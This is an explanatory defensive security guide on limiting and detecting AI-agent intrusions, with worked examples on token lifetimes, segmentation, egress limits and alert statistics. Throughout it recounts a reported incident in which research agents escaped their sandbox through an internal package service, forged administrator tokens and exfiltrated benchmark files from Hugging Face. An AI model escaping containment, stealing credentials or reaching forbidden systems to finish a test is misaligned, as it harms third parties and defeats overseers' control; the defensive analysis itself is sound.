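Under least privilege, each account and program gets only the permissions it needs. This limits lateral movement and collection. If a clerk's account can open invoices but not contracts, an intruder with the clerk's password can't read the contracts either. CISA applies the same principle to machines, saying that a public-facing device should be able to reach only the internal systems it needs for its job.

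Roth goes further and argues for "defensive minimalism", which means cutting what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities that people need for their work. Roth argues that cheap agents can now examine every company's forgotten web pages and old applications. This is a persuasive reason to remove systems that nobody uses. Cutting back the rest requires finding out what people actually need, including things they need only once a year.

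The main drawbacks are that work and the delay whenever an employee has to ask for access. Permissions also accumulate because people keep their old ones when they change jobs. OpenAI warns that agents can combine permissions and credentials into attack paths that aren't apparent when a defender assesses each weakness separately. Calder can find many of the unneeded permissions by listing those that nobody has used for 90 days.

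One such limit worked for a while in OpenAI's own systems. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year but gave only anonymous access, and their later attempts to gain administrator rights with that access failed. Four days later they gained those rights by stealing the key that signed the tokens.

### Short-lived credentials

A token is a digital pass that a system issues after login so that a person or program doesn't have to log in again for every request. Making tokens expire sooner interrupts an intruder's continued access and leaves less time to move to other systems.

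If a thief is equally likely to steal a token at any moment of its life, the token has on average half its life left, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. The chance that a stolen token still works a time *t* after the theft is 1 − *t*/*L*, where *L* is its lifetime and *t* is no longer than *L*. For a three-hour attack, like the quickest in the FBI's account, the chance is 99.9% with a 90-day token, about 63% with an eight-hour token, and zero with a one-hour token.

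These figures assume that the thief can't get a replacement. An intruder who still controls the clerk's laptop can take the next token when it arrives. Thirty minutes is also long enough for an agent to run 180 commands at the pace Unit 42 measured, about one every ten seconds. Short lifetimes therefore protect best against credentials that leak into files and turn up months later. Mandiant traced suspicious activity at a global healthcare organisation to a long-lived credential from a developer's automated build system. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* advises companies to get rid of such credentials.

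Short-lived credentials depend on automatic renewal. If the renewal service at Tarnside fails, doctors could lose access to patient records within the hour, so the hospital needs a tested emergency procedure. Staff may also respond to repeated failures by creating a permanent credential as a temporary fix, which a regular search for credentials with no expiry date would find.

Short token lifetimes do not help if an intruder steals the signing key. A system signs each token with a secret key, and other systems accept any token that has a valid signature and has not expired. Whoever has the key can create new tokens with any rights and any expiry date. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents made themselves a new administrator token with signing material they found in a widely readable place, where earlier agents had left it. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program running on the target,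 because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted. The FBI also records that ARTEX users forged an administrator token with keys the victim had not replaced.

The signing key therefore deserves more protection than any single token, and should ideally be kept in a device that signs tokens without revealing the key. Calder can detect forgeries by comparing the tokens its systems accept with its record of issued tokens.

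### Segmentation

Suppose Calder has 200 machines on a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other. From a foothold on the clerk's laptop, an intruder can reach the other 199. If Calder divides the network into ten closed segments of 20 machines each, the intruder can reach only 19. Segmentation interrupts lateral movement even when the intruder holds a valid password for a machine in another segment, because the network blocks the connection before the intruder can log in.

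A useful network can't stay completely closed. Suppose one management server installs updates on all 200 machines and accepts connections from every segment. An intruder on one machine can then reach 20 others directly, and all 199 others after taking over that server, so the segments add only one step to the attack. The contents of each segment matter too, since an intruder who can reach only 19 other machines can still get the contracts if one of those machines holds them. Calder should group machines by what they do and how much harm their loss would cause, and give the management server the tightest rules.

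Most of the work in segmenting a network comes before any rules change, when somebody has to find out which connections the business depends on, including undocumented ones such as those used by a warehouse label printer. Segmentation then tends to fail through exceptions, as when a technician opens a route for a weekend repair and forgets to close it. OpenAI warns that gaps also arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and recommends that companies use their own AI agents to test continuously whether their limits still hold. OpenAI sells the models for such work, but a simple scheduled test would catch many of these gaps, for example by checking whether a test machine in accounts can connect to the contracts database when it should be blocked.

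### Why controls must be independent

Each of these controls can fail, so OpenAI argues that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. An attacker must then get past all of them at once.

Suppose Calder protects its contracts with three controls, and each fails against 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But suppose the same administrator account manages all three, and in 5% of attempts the intruder takes over that account and switches them off. Each control still fails against 10% of attempts overall, but in half of those failures the other two fail as well.

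| Arrangement | Attempt gets past three controls | Attempt gets past four controls |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One account can switch off every control | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The shared account makes an intruder about 50 times as likely to succeed. Adding a fourth control under the same account makes almost no difference, so Calder would gain far more from separate administrator accounts than from another product. Testing each control separately would not reveal the problem, because each fails 10% of the time whether or not the controls share an account.

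In OpenAI's test environment, the internal service that gave agents a route to the internet was a shared weakness of this kind. On 9 July the outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to connect, but the agent got past them through the service. OpenAI has since added two separate layers of network isolation, one around each agent's workspace and another in the surrounding infrastructure. Hugging Face's network protections had a similar weakness, because the agents got past them with stolen VPN credentials.

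An overlapping control can also work as intended. The FBI records that security software on the machines blocked attempts by ARTEX users to move to domain controllers, which manage logins on a Windows network. The software protects only the machines it runs on, and the FBI found agents listing the Windows machines that lacked one such product.

The argument is weak because it assumes that an attacker must get past all the controls at once. In the example with independent failures, an attacker who has to start again after every failed attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average, while one who can keep each gain and work on the next control separately needs about 30, or 10 per control. OpenAI's agents could do much the same through their message board. Extra controls are therefore worth much more if defenders notice that the first control has failed and take away what the intruder has gained.

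More layers also mean more work. Tufin notes that multiple layers of firewalls can be troublesome, and a company with two technicians may manage three controls well but not six. Before buying a fourth control, Calder could list the account, supplier and machine that each existing one depends on. Any name that appears twice is a shared weakness, and removing it may take only a new password and an afternoon's work.

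## Filtering outbound traffic to block remote control and data theft

An intruder with a foothold in Calder Freight's network needs outbound connections to control the clerk's laptop remotely and to steal the contracts, unless somebody carries the contracts out of the building on a disk. Calder can set rules for those connections in advance.

An AI agent depends on the results of its actions even more than ordinary malware does, because it adapts to them. If the model runs outside Calder's network, as it does when the operator uses a commercial service, each error has to leave the network before the model can respond to it. If the program on the laptop loses this channel, it can only follow the instructions it already has, much like a worm. It can still do harm, such as encrypting files, so egress filtering doesn't replace the controls inside the network.

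Calder should introduce the controls below in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For instance, an inspecting proxy achieves little if a laptop can reach the internet without it.

### Refusing by default

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* applies the deny-by-default rule to both incoming and outgoing traffic, but companies often apply it strictly to incoming traffic and hardly at all to outgoing traffic. Radack (2009) justifies the rule in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* on the grounds that an organisation generally has no need for traffic that its policy doesn't expressly permit. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre also calls deny-by-default best practice in *Ingress & Egress Filtering*, and adds that short lists of rules are easier to manage.

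Calder first has to find every way out of its network. Besides the main internet line, it may have a backup line, a mobile router in the warehouse, and a separate connection that technicians use to manage the equipment. NIST advises limiting the number of external connections because fewer are easier to monitor. The technicians can then log outgoing traffic for a month, ask what each connection is for, and write rules for the ones the business needs. They should start with the servers, which contact few outside machines, and leave the staff laptops until last.

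This blocks outbound connections of any type Calder never uses, and all outbound connections from machines that have no permitted route. The main drawback is broken services. A month of logs will miss tax software that connects once a quarter, and the first sign of the mistake may be a late filing. Someone has to be available to fix such problems quickly, or staff will press for a rule that permits everything.

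Exceptions to the outbound filter need an end date. Suppose the supplier of Calder's warehouse scanners needs a connection for a two-week repair. Under NIST's procedure, Calder would record the business need for the exception and how long that need will last, review all exceptions at set intervals, and remove those that are no longer needed. Without a recorded end date, someone reviewing the exception a year later can't tell whether the warehouse still depends on it.

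Refusing outbound connections by default intrudes little on privacy, since the firewall only has to check which machine tried to connect to what. But it leaves a large gap. Calder's staff need the web, so a rule has to permit web traffic, which an intruder's program can also use.

### An allowlist for each workload

A workload is a job that a machine or program does, such as running the tracking website. The web is indispensable to a clerk but not to a database, so one list of permitted destinations for the whole company would be far too generous to most of its machines. Separate allowlists for Calder might look like this:

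| Workload | Permitted destinations outside its segment | What is likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts database | Calder's internal backup and update servers | Automatic updates direct from the vendor |
| Tracking website | The payment company and the internal update server | A map or advertisement loaded from a new supplier |
| Label printers | The warehouse server | The manufacturer's remote support |
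| Mail system | Other mail servers, the spam-filtering service | Little, if the list is complete |
| Staff laptops | The web, through a proxy | Programs that can't use a proxy |

The first three rows provide most of the protection. An intruder who takes over the contracts database can't control it directly from the internet or send the contracts straight out, and has to find another machine with a better route. This works even if the intruder's destination is new. A blocklist refuses known bad destinations and permits everything else, so it works only if somebody has already reported the destination. An agent that can easily set up new infrastructure weakens blocklists, just as it weakens other indicators of compromise.

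Allowlists need continual updating because suppliers change. They are also hard to write using IP addresses, because a large cloud provider may serve thousands of unrelated customers from the same range of addresses and move them around without notice. If Calder permits only the payment company's current address, the connection may fail next week. If it permits the whole range, it also permits machines that anyone, including the intruder, can rent. Calder therefore needs a control that can distinguish sites by name, especially for laptops.

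### An inspecting proxy

A proxy is a server that connects to outside sites on behalf of other machines. When the clerk opens a news site, the laptop connects to the proxy and the proxy makes a second connection to the site. Radack notes that the laptop and the site never connect directly and that some proxies require each user to log in. The firewall can then refuse web traffic from every laptop and accept it only from the proxy. According to NIST, this makes it possible to log each session and to block traffic by address, domain name or individual web page.

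Some malware fails at this point because it was built to connect directly and can't log in to the proxy. An inspecting proxy also checks the contents of traffic. It can block traffic that is disguised as web browsing but doesn't follow the web's format, or let staff read a file-sharing site without uploading to it. Some can allow Calder's own account at a storage company and block everyone else's, which filtering by address or site name can't do because both are the same for every account.

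Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it, inspect it and encrypt it again. Calder has to set every laptop to trust the proxy in place of the real site. This puts the proxy in the position an eavesdropper would want, and NIST warns that proxies can make eavesdropping possible, depending on how an organisation sets them up. The proxy handles passwords and private messages in readable form, so an intruder who took it over would gain more than from almost any laptop.

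Decrypting traffic reduces the staff's privacy. An employee who writes to a doctor during a lunch break would not expect the employer's equipment to decrypt the message. Calder can exempt banks and health services from decryption, restrict who may read the logs, and delete them after a fixed period. It should also tell the staff plainly what it inspects. Each exemption leaves some traffic uninspected, but the exempted sites would be of little use to most intruders because they don't let strangers store files.

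The proxy also causes technical problems. Some programs reject its substitute certificate and stop working, and NIST notes that proxies can interfere with VPNs. If the clerk's laptop at home uses the VPN only for Calder's systems and the home connection for everything else, an arrangement called split tunnelling, most of its traffic never reaches the proxy. NIST says organisations should prevent split tunnelling unless they have secured it, for example by restricting it to approved addresses that the user can't change. Sending everything through the VPN is safer, but it puts every video call from home onto Calder's internet line.

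An inspecting proxy can't recognise the contents of a file that the intruder encrypted before sending it. Requiring a login to the proxy doesn't help much either if the intruder's program runs under the clerk's account, because the proxy may treat the program's traffic as the clerk's.

### Control of name lookups

Before a laptop can connect to a site by name, it must look up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). In *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, published by NIST in March, Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026) recommend using this lookup to block connections. The organisation runs or rents a lookup server that does not give out addresses for harmful or forbidden names, so the connection usually never begins. This also works for printers and medical scanners, since they use the same lookup service and need no extra software.

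DNS lookups also need controlling because they can carry data. A request can travel from Calder through DNS to a server run by whoever owns the domain name, so an intruder can use lookups for remote control or slow exfiltration even if the firewall blocks everything else. Rose and colleagues quote CISA's description of DNS infrastructure as "a common threat vector for attack campaigns".

Calder therefore lets only its own approved lookup servers send lookups outside its network. It uses its device management software to stop people from choosing a different lookup service on their laptops. Rose and colleagues favour encrypting lookups, and American civilian agencies have to do it where the technology allows, because encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering them. But one common form of encryption makes lookups resemble ordinary web traffic, so Calder also has to block the names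 and addresses of outside services that offer it. For machines with one narrow job, such as Tarnside's imaging equipment, the guide suggests a much stricter arrangement in which the lookup server answers only lookups for the few systems the equipment needs.

A record of lookups shows roughly which sites each employee visited, though not what they read there. If Calder rents the service from a cloud company, that company can also see the record. Rose and colleagues list this loss of confidentiality as a disadvantage of cloud services, along with slower answers and greater difficulty tracing a request to a particular machine. Logging every lookup can also slow the service down, and a mistaken block can cut off a legitimate supplier until someone finds the cause.

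Filtering name lookups is fairly weak by itself. A program that already has a numerical address doesn't need a lookup, so the firewall's allowlists still have to apply. No lookup service would have blocked the names used for remote control at Hugging Face, because they belonged to ordinary public services.

### Limits on volume

A volume limit caps how much data can leave, regardless of its content or destination. It barely reduces privacy, because the equipment only has to count bytes. The limit can be either a rate limit, which sets a maximum speed, or a quota, which sets a maximum total for a period such as a day.

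Sending a file of *S* bytes at a limit of *R* bits per second takes 8*S*/*R* seconds, since a byte has eight bits. At 10 Mbit/s, 1 TB takes 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. The table compares that limit with a fast line and a stricter limit. It includes Tarnside's 650,000 patient records, assuming 20 KB of text each, and the two private benchmark files that the agents took from Hugging Face.

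| Data | Size | 1 Gbit/s line, no limit | Limit of 10 Mbit/s | Limit of 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A password or key | 2 KB | Under a millisecond | 2 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |
| Smaller Hugging Face file | 16 MB | 0.1 seconds | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Larger Hugging Face file | 731 MB | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Tarnside's patient records, text only | 13 GB | 1.7 minutes | 2.9 hours | 29 hours |
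| A large archive | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |

A rate limit therefore delays bulk theft, but it gives little protection to small files and no useful protection to credentials. Even a limit a thousand times stricter than 10 Mbit/s would let a 2 KB key out in under two seconds.

The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to stop the theft. If Tarnside notices the theft and cuts the connection after *T* seconds, it has lost at most *R* × *T* ÷ 8 bytes. At 10 Mbit/s, that is 4.5 GB if the response takes an hour, or about 225,000 patient records. If the theft starts at six on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, the loss could reach 283 GB, which is more than enough for every record. The hospital can also choose the limit based on the loss it could tolerate. To lose no more than 1 GB in the first hour, it needs a limit of about 2.2 Mbit/s, but 1 GB still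 amounts to about 50,000 records.

The limit has to apply to the total traffic leaving the network as well as to each machine. If each machine had its own 10 Mbit/s limit and the network had none, the 41 workers that the agents reached at Hugging Face could together send 410 Mbit/s. Sending 1 TB would then take about 5.4 hours, compared with 9.3 days at 10 Mbit/s in total.

But one limit on all of Calder's traffic would stop the business, because 10 Mbit/s shared among 300 employees is about 33 kbit/s each, far too little for a video call. Calder would do better to limit the servers that hold valuable data, and to limit traffic from laptops only when it goes to unfamiliar destinations. A nightly backup of 200 GB to an outside company would take 44 hours at 10 Mbit/s, so Calder has to exempt it. An intruder who can redirect the backup could then send data out through it without a limit, so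 the exemption should name one destination and one account.

Quotas are better than rate limits against a patient thief. A limit of 10 Mbit/s still lets 108 GB out every day. If a server normally sends 50 MB a day to outside addresses, a daily quota of 500 MB leaves room for busy days, and stealing 1 TB would take about five and a half years. The quota would also interrupt the transfer of the 731 MB file after about seven minutes. But a quota stops legitimate work completely when it runs out, so Calder needs somebody who can check the reason and raise it at short notice.

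### Model weights, an asset too large to steal quickly

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's supervision. A limit on the volume of outbound data is unusually well suited to protecting them. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it has put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its weights. According to Crouse (2025) in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the announcement came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model. The bandwidth controls were among more than 100 security controls, which also included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

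Anthropic reasons that the size of model weights gives the defender an advantage. It expected to lower its limits on outbound bandwidth until an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights out before somebody noticed, even after compromising much of the rest of the company's systems. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each is 2 TB, which would take 18.5 days to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

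A strict limit on outbound data interferes with much less legitimate work in an environment that holds model weights than it would at a hospital that sends scans to specialists. The model's answers to users are mostly text, and a million words of English come to only about 6 MB. A partial copy of the weights is also worth far less than a whole one. Half of a model's weights probably won't run as a useful model, whereas a thief with half of Tarnside's records can still blackmail half of its patients.

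The limit on outbound traffic doesn't protect small secrets. A written description of how Anthropic trains its models might fit in a few kilobytes, and a rival could find it almost as valuable as the weights. The company was also defending mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. An attacker who could stay hidden for months, or change the limit itself, could get around it much more easily, so the protection depends heavily on who controls the equipment that enforces the limit.

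### Traffic that the rules permit

The most serious weakness of egress filtering is that it must let some traffic through. A public service that Calder has good reason to permit, such as a file-sharing site, can carry an intruder's instructions and stolen data alongside everyone else's traffic. Hugging Face's workers presumably needed to reach Hugging Face's own site for their work, so even a strict allowlist would probably have included a site that the agents used to control them. The smaller benchmark file also left through that site.

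According to OpenAI, an agent running on the outside sandbox used a forged token to download the larger benchmark file from a user's account. The traffic looked like a customer downloading a file from a site that exists to serve files. Rules about which connections a worker may open don't apply to downloads requested from outside, and a firewall has to let the site's replies out. A cap on how much each account can download might have helped a little. The stronger protections are inside the network, mainly guarding the key that signs tokens. In Calder's case, the tracking website should have no access to the contracts.

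An internal service with internet access can also become an indirect way out. OpenAI's test environment used an internal package service, which fetched software from the internet so that agents' workspaces would not have to contact public sites themselves. Agents in a training run first got out through this service by 26 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around that time. In early July, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make, but agents got out again within days.

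Repairing the known flaws did not remove the connection, so an attacker who finds another flaw could still use it. Calder probably has several services like this, including its update server, backup system and mail system. An AI assistant that can read internal files and open web pages also counts. For each service, Calder should check which machines can send it requests and whether those requests can make it contact an address the requester chooses.

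### What OpenAI changed in its research network

OpenAI began on 20 July by denying workloads in the affected research environment all outbound network access and blocking their access to the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It also deleted private links to a web cache through which some research work could read internet pages.

In August, OpenAI described its lasting changes, some of which were still under way. It is restricting outbound access to a small set of approved destinations. The restriction applies to routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links, which the earlier rules had not adequately covered. High-risk workloads may have no direct or indirect internet access except through a cached service for specific tasks. Other research work can use the service to fetch live pages only after case-by-case approval.

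OpenAI also wants to prevent a compromised workload from changing the rules that confine it. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created new entry points in its public cloud that potentially exposed part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. The company now blocks the creation of such entry points and enforces network limits with independent firewalls outside the workloads. It checks even approved connections for intrusion, data theft and unusual traffic volume.

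These changes address both of the indirect routes that OpenAI's agents used, the package service and the web cache. It is unclear how well the changes work, because OpenAI has described the design but has not published the results of tests against it. They will probably slow its researchers. OpenAI had allowed package and web access because some of the work needed it, and a researcher who used to install a new program in a minute may now have to wait for approval. A developer with dangerous models has good reason to accept that delay. Calder has less reason to accept it for its laptops, but it could easily treat its contracts database as a high-risk workload.

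### Testing that the rules still hold

Outbound filtering becomes less effective over time when exceptions are forgotten, as happens with segmentation, when suppliers move to new addresses, or when someone connects a new line without a filter. An auditor can find some of these problems by reviewing documents. In a procedure on STIG Viewer (2025), a website that reproduces US military security checklists, the reviewer obtains the list of authorised destinations and checks that every active outbound connection has a filter, including the one used for management. A missing list is itself a failure, because nobody can tell whether a rule is correct without a record of what it should permit.

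Outbound filtering rules need to be tested as well as reviewed, because only a test shows how the network actually behaves. NIST tells organisations to conduct exfiltration tests at regular intervals, which each organisation sets for itself. Calder could set up a server outside its network and have a machine of each type try to send it a harmless file of made-up data. The contracts database should fail to connect at all. A laptop might succeed, but only through the proxy and at the permitted speed. The test should include a few connections that ought to work, because otherwise a machine with a broken cable would appear to be protected.

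Calder also has to test the indirect routes. Siddik recommends that anyone running a capable agent list every way out of its environment and test each one before the run starts. A description of the network isn't enough. In Anthropic's three incidents, models had live internet access in an exercise described to them as offline. At Calder, a tester on a machine with no internet access could check whether the update server will fetch an outside page for it.

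How often Calder should test depends on how long it can tolerate an open gap. If a gap is equally likely to appear at any time, a yearly test leaves it open for six months on average, a weekly test for three and a half days, and a daily test for 12 hours. The fastest intruders described by the FBI needed less than three hours, so they could exploit a gap before a daily test found it, but an automatic daily test takes almost no effort to run. Calder should also run the tests after every change to the rules.

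The last thing to test is what happens when the equipment fails. NIST requires boundary devices to fail securely, so a broken proxy must stop traffic rather than let it bypass the proxy. At Tarnside, that could cut off results from an outside laboratory, so the hospital needs a second proxy or a phone number that the laboratory will answer at night. Calder can switch off its proxy one Sunday morning and check that the laptops lose web access.

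## Detecting an AI-run intrusion

Firewalls, permissions and outbound filters all have to let some activity through, so an intruder who does only what they permit can stay until somebody notices. Catching the intruder requires software to raise an alert and a person, or a program with the authority to act, to respond to it. In July 2026, alerts went off at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, but both companies responded too late.

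Detection is worth more against an attacker that keeps trying. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that a barrier is still useful against an agent that can attempt it repeatedly, because each attempt is another chance to catch the agent. They cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce the attacker's chance of success. An agent that quickly tries everything therefore reveals itself sooner than a patient one, as long as somebody reads the alerts.

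### Signature rules

A signature rule raises an alert when an event matches a written description of something known to be bad. The narrowest rules match an indicator of compromise, such as the address of a server that an intruder used against another company. If a laptop at Calder contacts that address, there is rarely an innocent explanation, so such rules cause few false alarms. A technician can also see at once why the alert went off.

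They work only if somebody has seen the attack before and it looks the same the next time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to break both conditions. They cite malware that Google documented in 2025, which was designed to have a language model rewrite its whole source code every hour. A fingerprint of that file could be out of date before Calder received it.

Detection rules last longer if they describe a result the intruder needs. Vectra AI's *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* explains that attackers can change their tools quickly, but their objectives limit how they can behave. For example, a program that processes uploaded files seldom has a good reason to open a command line, whatever flaw made it do so. Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends watching for four such results: a server program starting something it normally wouldn't,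 the collection of credentials, the use of those credentials, and contact with an unusual destination. It also recommends keeping these alerts on for approved AI agents.

This argument is sound because a new tool doesn't let an agent skip a stage, though both companies sell products based on it. The evidence that particular rules would have caught the July intrusion is weaker. Elastic matched its rules to public accounts of the attack, replayed the attack with mock data, and says it isn't claiming complete coverage.

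### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack, only a baseline of normal activity for each account or machine.

Suppose the clerk in Calder's accounts department opens an average of 12 shared files a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and Calder sets the alert at three standard deviations above the average, or 24 files. If the daily counts followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of days would exceed the limit by chance, or roughly one working day in three years. But if Calder tracks ten such measures for each of its 300 employees, it makes 3,000 comparisons a day and gets about four false alarms daily. The real number would be higher, because office work is uneven. At the end of a quarter, the clerk may legitimately open 60 files in a day.

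The limit also misses slow theft. Someone who copies 20 files a day never exceeds it and has 400 files after 20 working days, so Calder needs a monthly count as well as a daily one. If the intruder was already inside when Calder recorded the baseline, the software will treat the intruder's activity as normal.

An organisation's own AI agents are a newer difficulty. SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders to look for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human. This is good advice for a backup account, which should do the same few things every night, but it helps much less with Tarnside Hospitals' appointment agent, which is normally fast and tireless. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that hostile agents could blend in with approved ones because both use the same administrative tools. They propose giving approved agents an identifier that other systems can verify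 and log. An intruder's agent would probably not carry one, but Tarnside could then set aside its own agents' traffic and look more closely at the remaining automated activity.

### What each method can see

| Method | Remote control | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on a known indicator | Contact with a reported address | A known intruder's tool on another machine | An upload to a reported address |
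| Rule on behaviour | A server program connecting to somewhere it has no need to reach | A machine's own credential used from a different machine | Any outbound transfer from the contracts database |
| Anomaly detection | A new destination, or requests at very regular intervals | An account's first login to a system, or a run of refused requests | Far more data than usual |
| Correlation of alerts | An unfamiliar program, then regular outbound requests | A credential read on one machine and soon used on another | Unusual reading of records, then outbound traffic |

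The check in the first row would have missed the control channel at Hugging Face, because the channel ran through familiar public services. Its timing was more distinctive. According to OpenAI, the control program on each worker checked for new instructions every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. No person browses like that, but plenty of legitimate monitoring software does, so Calder would have to list its own regular programs before an alert on regular timing was much use.

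Lateral movement with stolen credentials leaves few traces on the network. The useful traces are in the logs of the systems that manage accounts, cloud services and clusters. Elastic recommends combining those logs with records from the machines, so that a defender can see both the theft of a credential and its first use. The traces it lists include refused requests and a sudden burst of queries about an account's permissions.

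Exfiltration is the hardest of the three to detect if the attacker takes only selected data, as the agents at Hugging Face did. Anomaly detection is more likely to catch the theft one step earlier, when an account starts reading data it has never read before.

### Published traces of AI agents

Defenders have begun to publish what distinguishes an agent from a human intruder. The best list comes from the Hugging Face intrusion, by way of Elastic:

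- The attacker repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart, either because several agents were working in parallel or because one had lost track of its own progress.
- Skilled steps were followed by malformed or pointless ones.
- The attacker took routes that no person would choose, such as breaking into production systems to solve a test problem.
- Searches and records contained words from the test, which gave away what the agents wanted.
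- The attacker left encryption keys and other material behind.

Another sign is a burst of discovery, a sudden effort to find out which machines and services exist. One such burst set off OpenAI's alert in June. SANS adds that Hugging Face's responders had to work through events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. This material helps to identify an agent, but it also slows defenders, who have to establish that the apparent rootkits aren't real.

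These traces can suggest an AI-run intrusion, but they are not reliable evidence of one. No publisher has said how often each trace appears in ordinary traffic, so nobody can calculate how many false alarms it would cause. Broken scripts also repeat themselves and make malformed requests. A fast tempo is weak evidence too, because ordinary automation is fast. Elastic therefore treats the traces as context for other alerts and advises against blocking anything because of a single trace.

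Some of the traces may also be peculiar to OpenAI's agents. A criminal's agent would have no reason to search for benchmark names. Repeated actions and lost context are more likely to appear in other intrusions. Dekel and Fakterman report that the campaigns they tracked for Unit 42 left "distinct operational traces" even though the attackers used standard tools. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect such patterns to shift as attackers change models and agent frameworks, so a list made in July 2026 may be of little use by summer 2027.

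For Calder, detecting an intruder matters more than determining whether it is an AI agent. Signs of an agent are mainly a reason to respond faster.

### Why most alerts are false

Hostile events are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose Tarnside's systems record 10 million events a day, of which 100 belong to an intruder. A detector that catches 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

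In general, if there are *N* events of which *h* are hostile, and the detector has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

*dh* ÷ (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*)).

Because *N* is far larger than *h*, the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Perfect detection would add ten true alerts and leave the share at 1%. Cutting *f* to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%.

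| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Examining 10,090 alerts a day at 30 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours. Tarnside's five security staff have 40 hours a day between them, enough for 80 alerts. They need to find only one of the 90 true alerts to discover the intruder, and if they pick 80 alerts at random, the chance that at least one is real is about 51%. They would still have to recognise it after seeing, on average, more than a hundred false alerts in a row, which would make them inclined to dismiss it too.

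AI can help sort alerts. Elastic advertises that its own security team has cut triage, the first look that decides whether an alert deserves investigation, from 30 minutes to under 3. At that speed, Tarnside's staff could check 800 alerts a day and expect to find about seven real ones. Alternatively, the hospital could have a model filter the alerts first. If the model kept 95% of the real alerts and dismissed 98% of the false ones, about 86 real and 200 false alerts would remain, so 30% of the alerts staff read would be real.

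These percentages are invented, and they assume that the model dismisses true alerts no more often than it would in a test on past alerts. A triage model reads logs that contain text written by the attacker. The fake-looking rootkits at Hugging Face apparently weren't meant to mislead anyone, but another attacker could plant misleading text, so Tarnside should have a person check a random sample of the alerts the model dismisses.

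### What correlation gains

Correlation means grouping alerts that concern the same account, machine or period into one case. Suppose 5,000 accounts are active at Tarnside on a given day. Each account has three detectors, one for logins, one for the files it reads and one for outbound traffic. Each detector flags 80% of compromised accounts and 2% of the others.

One detector alone raises 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 false alarms a day. If Tarnside requires any two of the three to agree, and the detectors are independent, the chance of detecting a compromised account is

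3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896,

and the chance of flagging a harmless one is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012.

| Tarnside investigates when | Compromised accounts detected | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector raises an alert | 99.2% | 294 |
| One chosen detector raises an alert | 80% | 100 |
| Two of the three agree | 89.6% | 6 |
| All three agree | 51.2% | One every 25 days |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree catches more intruders than a single detector and causes about a seventeenth of the false alarms. If one account is compromised, roughly one alert in eight will be real, compared with one in 126 for a single detector. Five people can properly investigate six or seven cases a day.

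Most of this gain disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes. Suppose that on any day 1% of accounts do something harmless that sets off all three, as when a doctor at a conference logs in from a hotel and downloads a set of slides. Each detector still has a false-alarm rate of 2%, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem, but the two-of-three rule now raises about 50 false alarms a day instead of six. The detectors can also miss the same intrusions. If all three depend on the same log and 15% of intrusions never appear in it, the rule catches 84% of compromised accounts, and adding a fourth detector that reads the same log cannot raise that above 85%.

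Tarnside can check whether its three detectors err independently by counting how often they raise alarms together on days when nothing is wrong. Independent detectors should do this about six times a day. If it happens 50 times, the detectors share a cause of error.

Tarnside's rule groups alerts by account, but the agents at Hugging Face used many credentials and ran code on 41 workers. Vectra AI says such an intrusion can appear as separate signs: unusual activity in a cluster, suspicious use of privileges, a new device on the VPN and odd requests to a cloud service. Tarnside's rule could file these as four small cases. To connect them, Tarnside would need to link each account to the machines it was used on, and those machines to the credentials they held.

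Software can also fail to link alerts from the same attack when they are far apart in time. At Hugging Face, 11 and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of secrets and the first command on a worker, so software that combined only alerts from the same hour would have missed the connection. Combining alerts over a longer period captures more of the attack but also includes more unrelated alerts.

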